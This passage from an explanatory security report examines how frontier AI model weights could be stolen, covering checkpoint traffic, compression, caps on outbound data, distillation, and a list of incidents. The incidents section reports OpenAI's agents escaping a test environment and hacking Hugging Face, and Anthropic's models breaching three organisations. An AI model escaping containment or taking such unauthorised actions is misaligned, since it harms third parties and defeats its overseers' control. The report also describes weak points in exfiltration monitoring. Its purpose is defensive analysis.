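Detecting a theft by its volume is much harder during training, when a cluster regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the extra numbers needed to resume work after a failure. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint for a model of this size takes about 15 TB, and saving one every hour moves about 350 TB a day. A stolen terabyte would be 0.3% of that traffic. Most of this data stays inside the data centre, so a meter at the outer boundary would not count it. However, a developer that trains or runs its models at several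 sites has to send complete copies between them, and a theft disguised as one of those transfers could look routine. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy.

Compression could also make the target smaller than the table suggests. Companies normally compress a model only to the point where it still runs efficiently. Brown and colleagues found that a thief willing to use time and computing power to repair the model afterwards could compress it much further, which might shorten a transfer from months to days. They tested the repaired models mainly at sizes far below a trillion parameters, so the result may not fully apply to models that large, but the original file size is still not a safe minimum for how much data a thief would have to move.

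### Limits based on normal output

Several writers argue that developers should limit how much data can leave a data centre, instead of relying on someone to notice a theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no thief can have sent out more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for protecting weights against the most capable states, calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it still holds if every alarm fails.

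The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that customers and employees need. At the hypothetical service above, a cap equal to normal output would allow 30 GB a day. A thief who used all of it would have 1.05 TB in 35 days, but customers would stop getting answers. If the thief could divert only 1% without anyone noticing, taking the same amount would require almost ten years.

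Pictures would make the theft much faster. If each of the million users also received one 1 MB picture a day, normal output would rise to about a terabyte a day, and a thief who used 1% of it could finish copying the weights in about 100 days. The *SL5 Standard* acknowledges this weakness and requires other controls where outputs are too large. It also suggests processing bulky outputs next to the weights, so that less data crosses the boundary.

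Defenders can lower the cap by compressing the text they send, since text generally shrinks more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and proposes that the most capable models answer only short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outbound data. It recommends sending a message only in reply to a request. A thief could get around that rule by posing as a customer, so the paper combines it with identity checks and monitoring of replies.

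A company's researchers need more freedom than its customers, and RAND suggests letting them run any code on a server whose total output per year is below 1% of the size of the weights. In one of its examples, the server can send 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, stealing 1.05 TB would take 300 years, and stealing a quarter of a four-bit copy would take 37 years.

Another of RAND's examples is much less strict, allowing each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One account would need almost 90 years to take 1.05 TB, but a thief who controlled all 50 could take it in 21 months, and a quarter of a four-bit copy in less than three months. The limit on total output is therefore essential.

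RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The calculations suggest that both groups could be right, but about different systems. A very low cap can work for a server that only sends text, but may not work for one that sends video or supports unrestricted research.

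A cap of this kind does not protect the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques developers use to build better models. It identified 44 ways to steal these techniques, including conversations and glimpses of a screen. The experts consulted for the paper rated recruiting or deceiving employees as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. A useful technique may fit into a few pages, so Ding's theft is a better precedent here than APT1's. The main defence the paper recommends is dividing up the information so that fewer people know all of it.

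### Incidents at AI companies

No developer of frontier models appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole its weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone soon put it online. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 GB at two bytes each. In 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both developers had already given their models to outsiders, so these leaks do not show whether they would have noticed a theft from their own networks.

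RAND also lists a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data. Outsiders could have reached that much data, but no one is known to have taken it.

AI systems, rather than a human thief, carried out the best-known AI security incident of 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, which hosts models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. There appears to be no public figure for how many bytes they took.

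OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own systems, which is a warning about monitoring at AI developers. The case is weaker evidence about the theft of weights, because the commands used in an attack can be far too small to trigger an alarm set to catch a terabyte of data.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. The first breach was in April, at least three months before the announcement. No figure for the amount of data stolen in these breaches seems to be public either. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Meta and Google have seen similar behaviour from their agents.

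Companies can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI accused people linked to the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this in July 2026, but said they had not hacked its systems. OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests of one type over two days and had shut down the campaign by 28 July, about four weeks after it began. If each answer was 10 kilobytes, those requests produced only 160 MB. Measuring the amount of data sent would not detect such a campaign, and OpenAI found this one through the pattern of the prompts.

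Distillation is much better documented than the theft of weights. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in a November 2026 report that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Alper writes that only a few cases of stolen weights are known. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened, since spies would not announce a theft.

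Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their models' weights. Full answers would be unusually valuable because they would include failed attempts, which are almost entirely missing from the public record of data theft.
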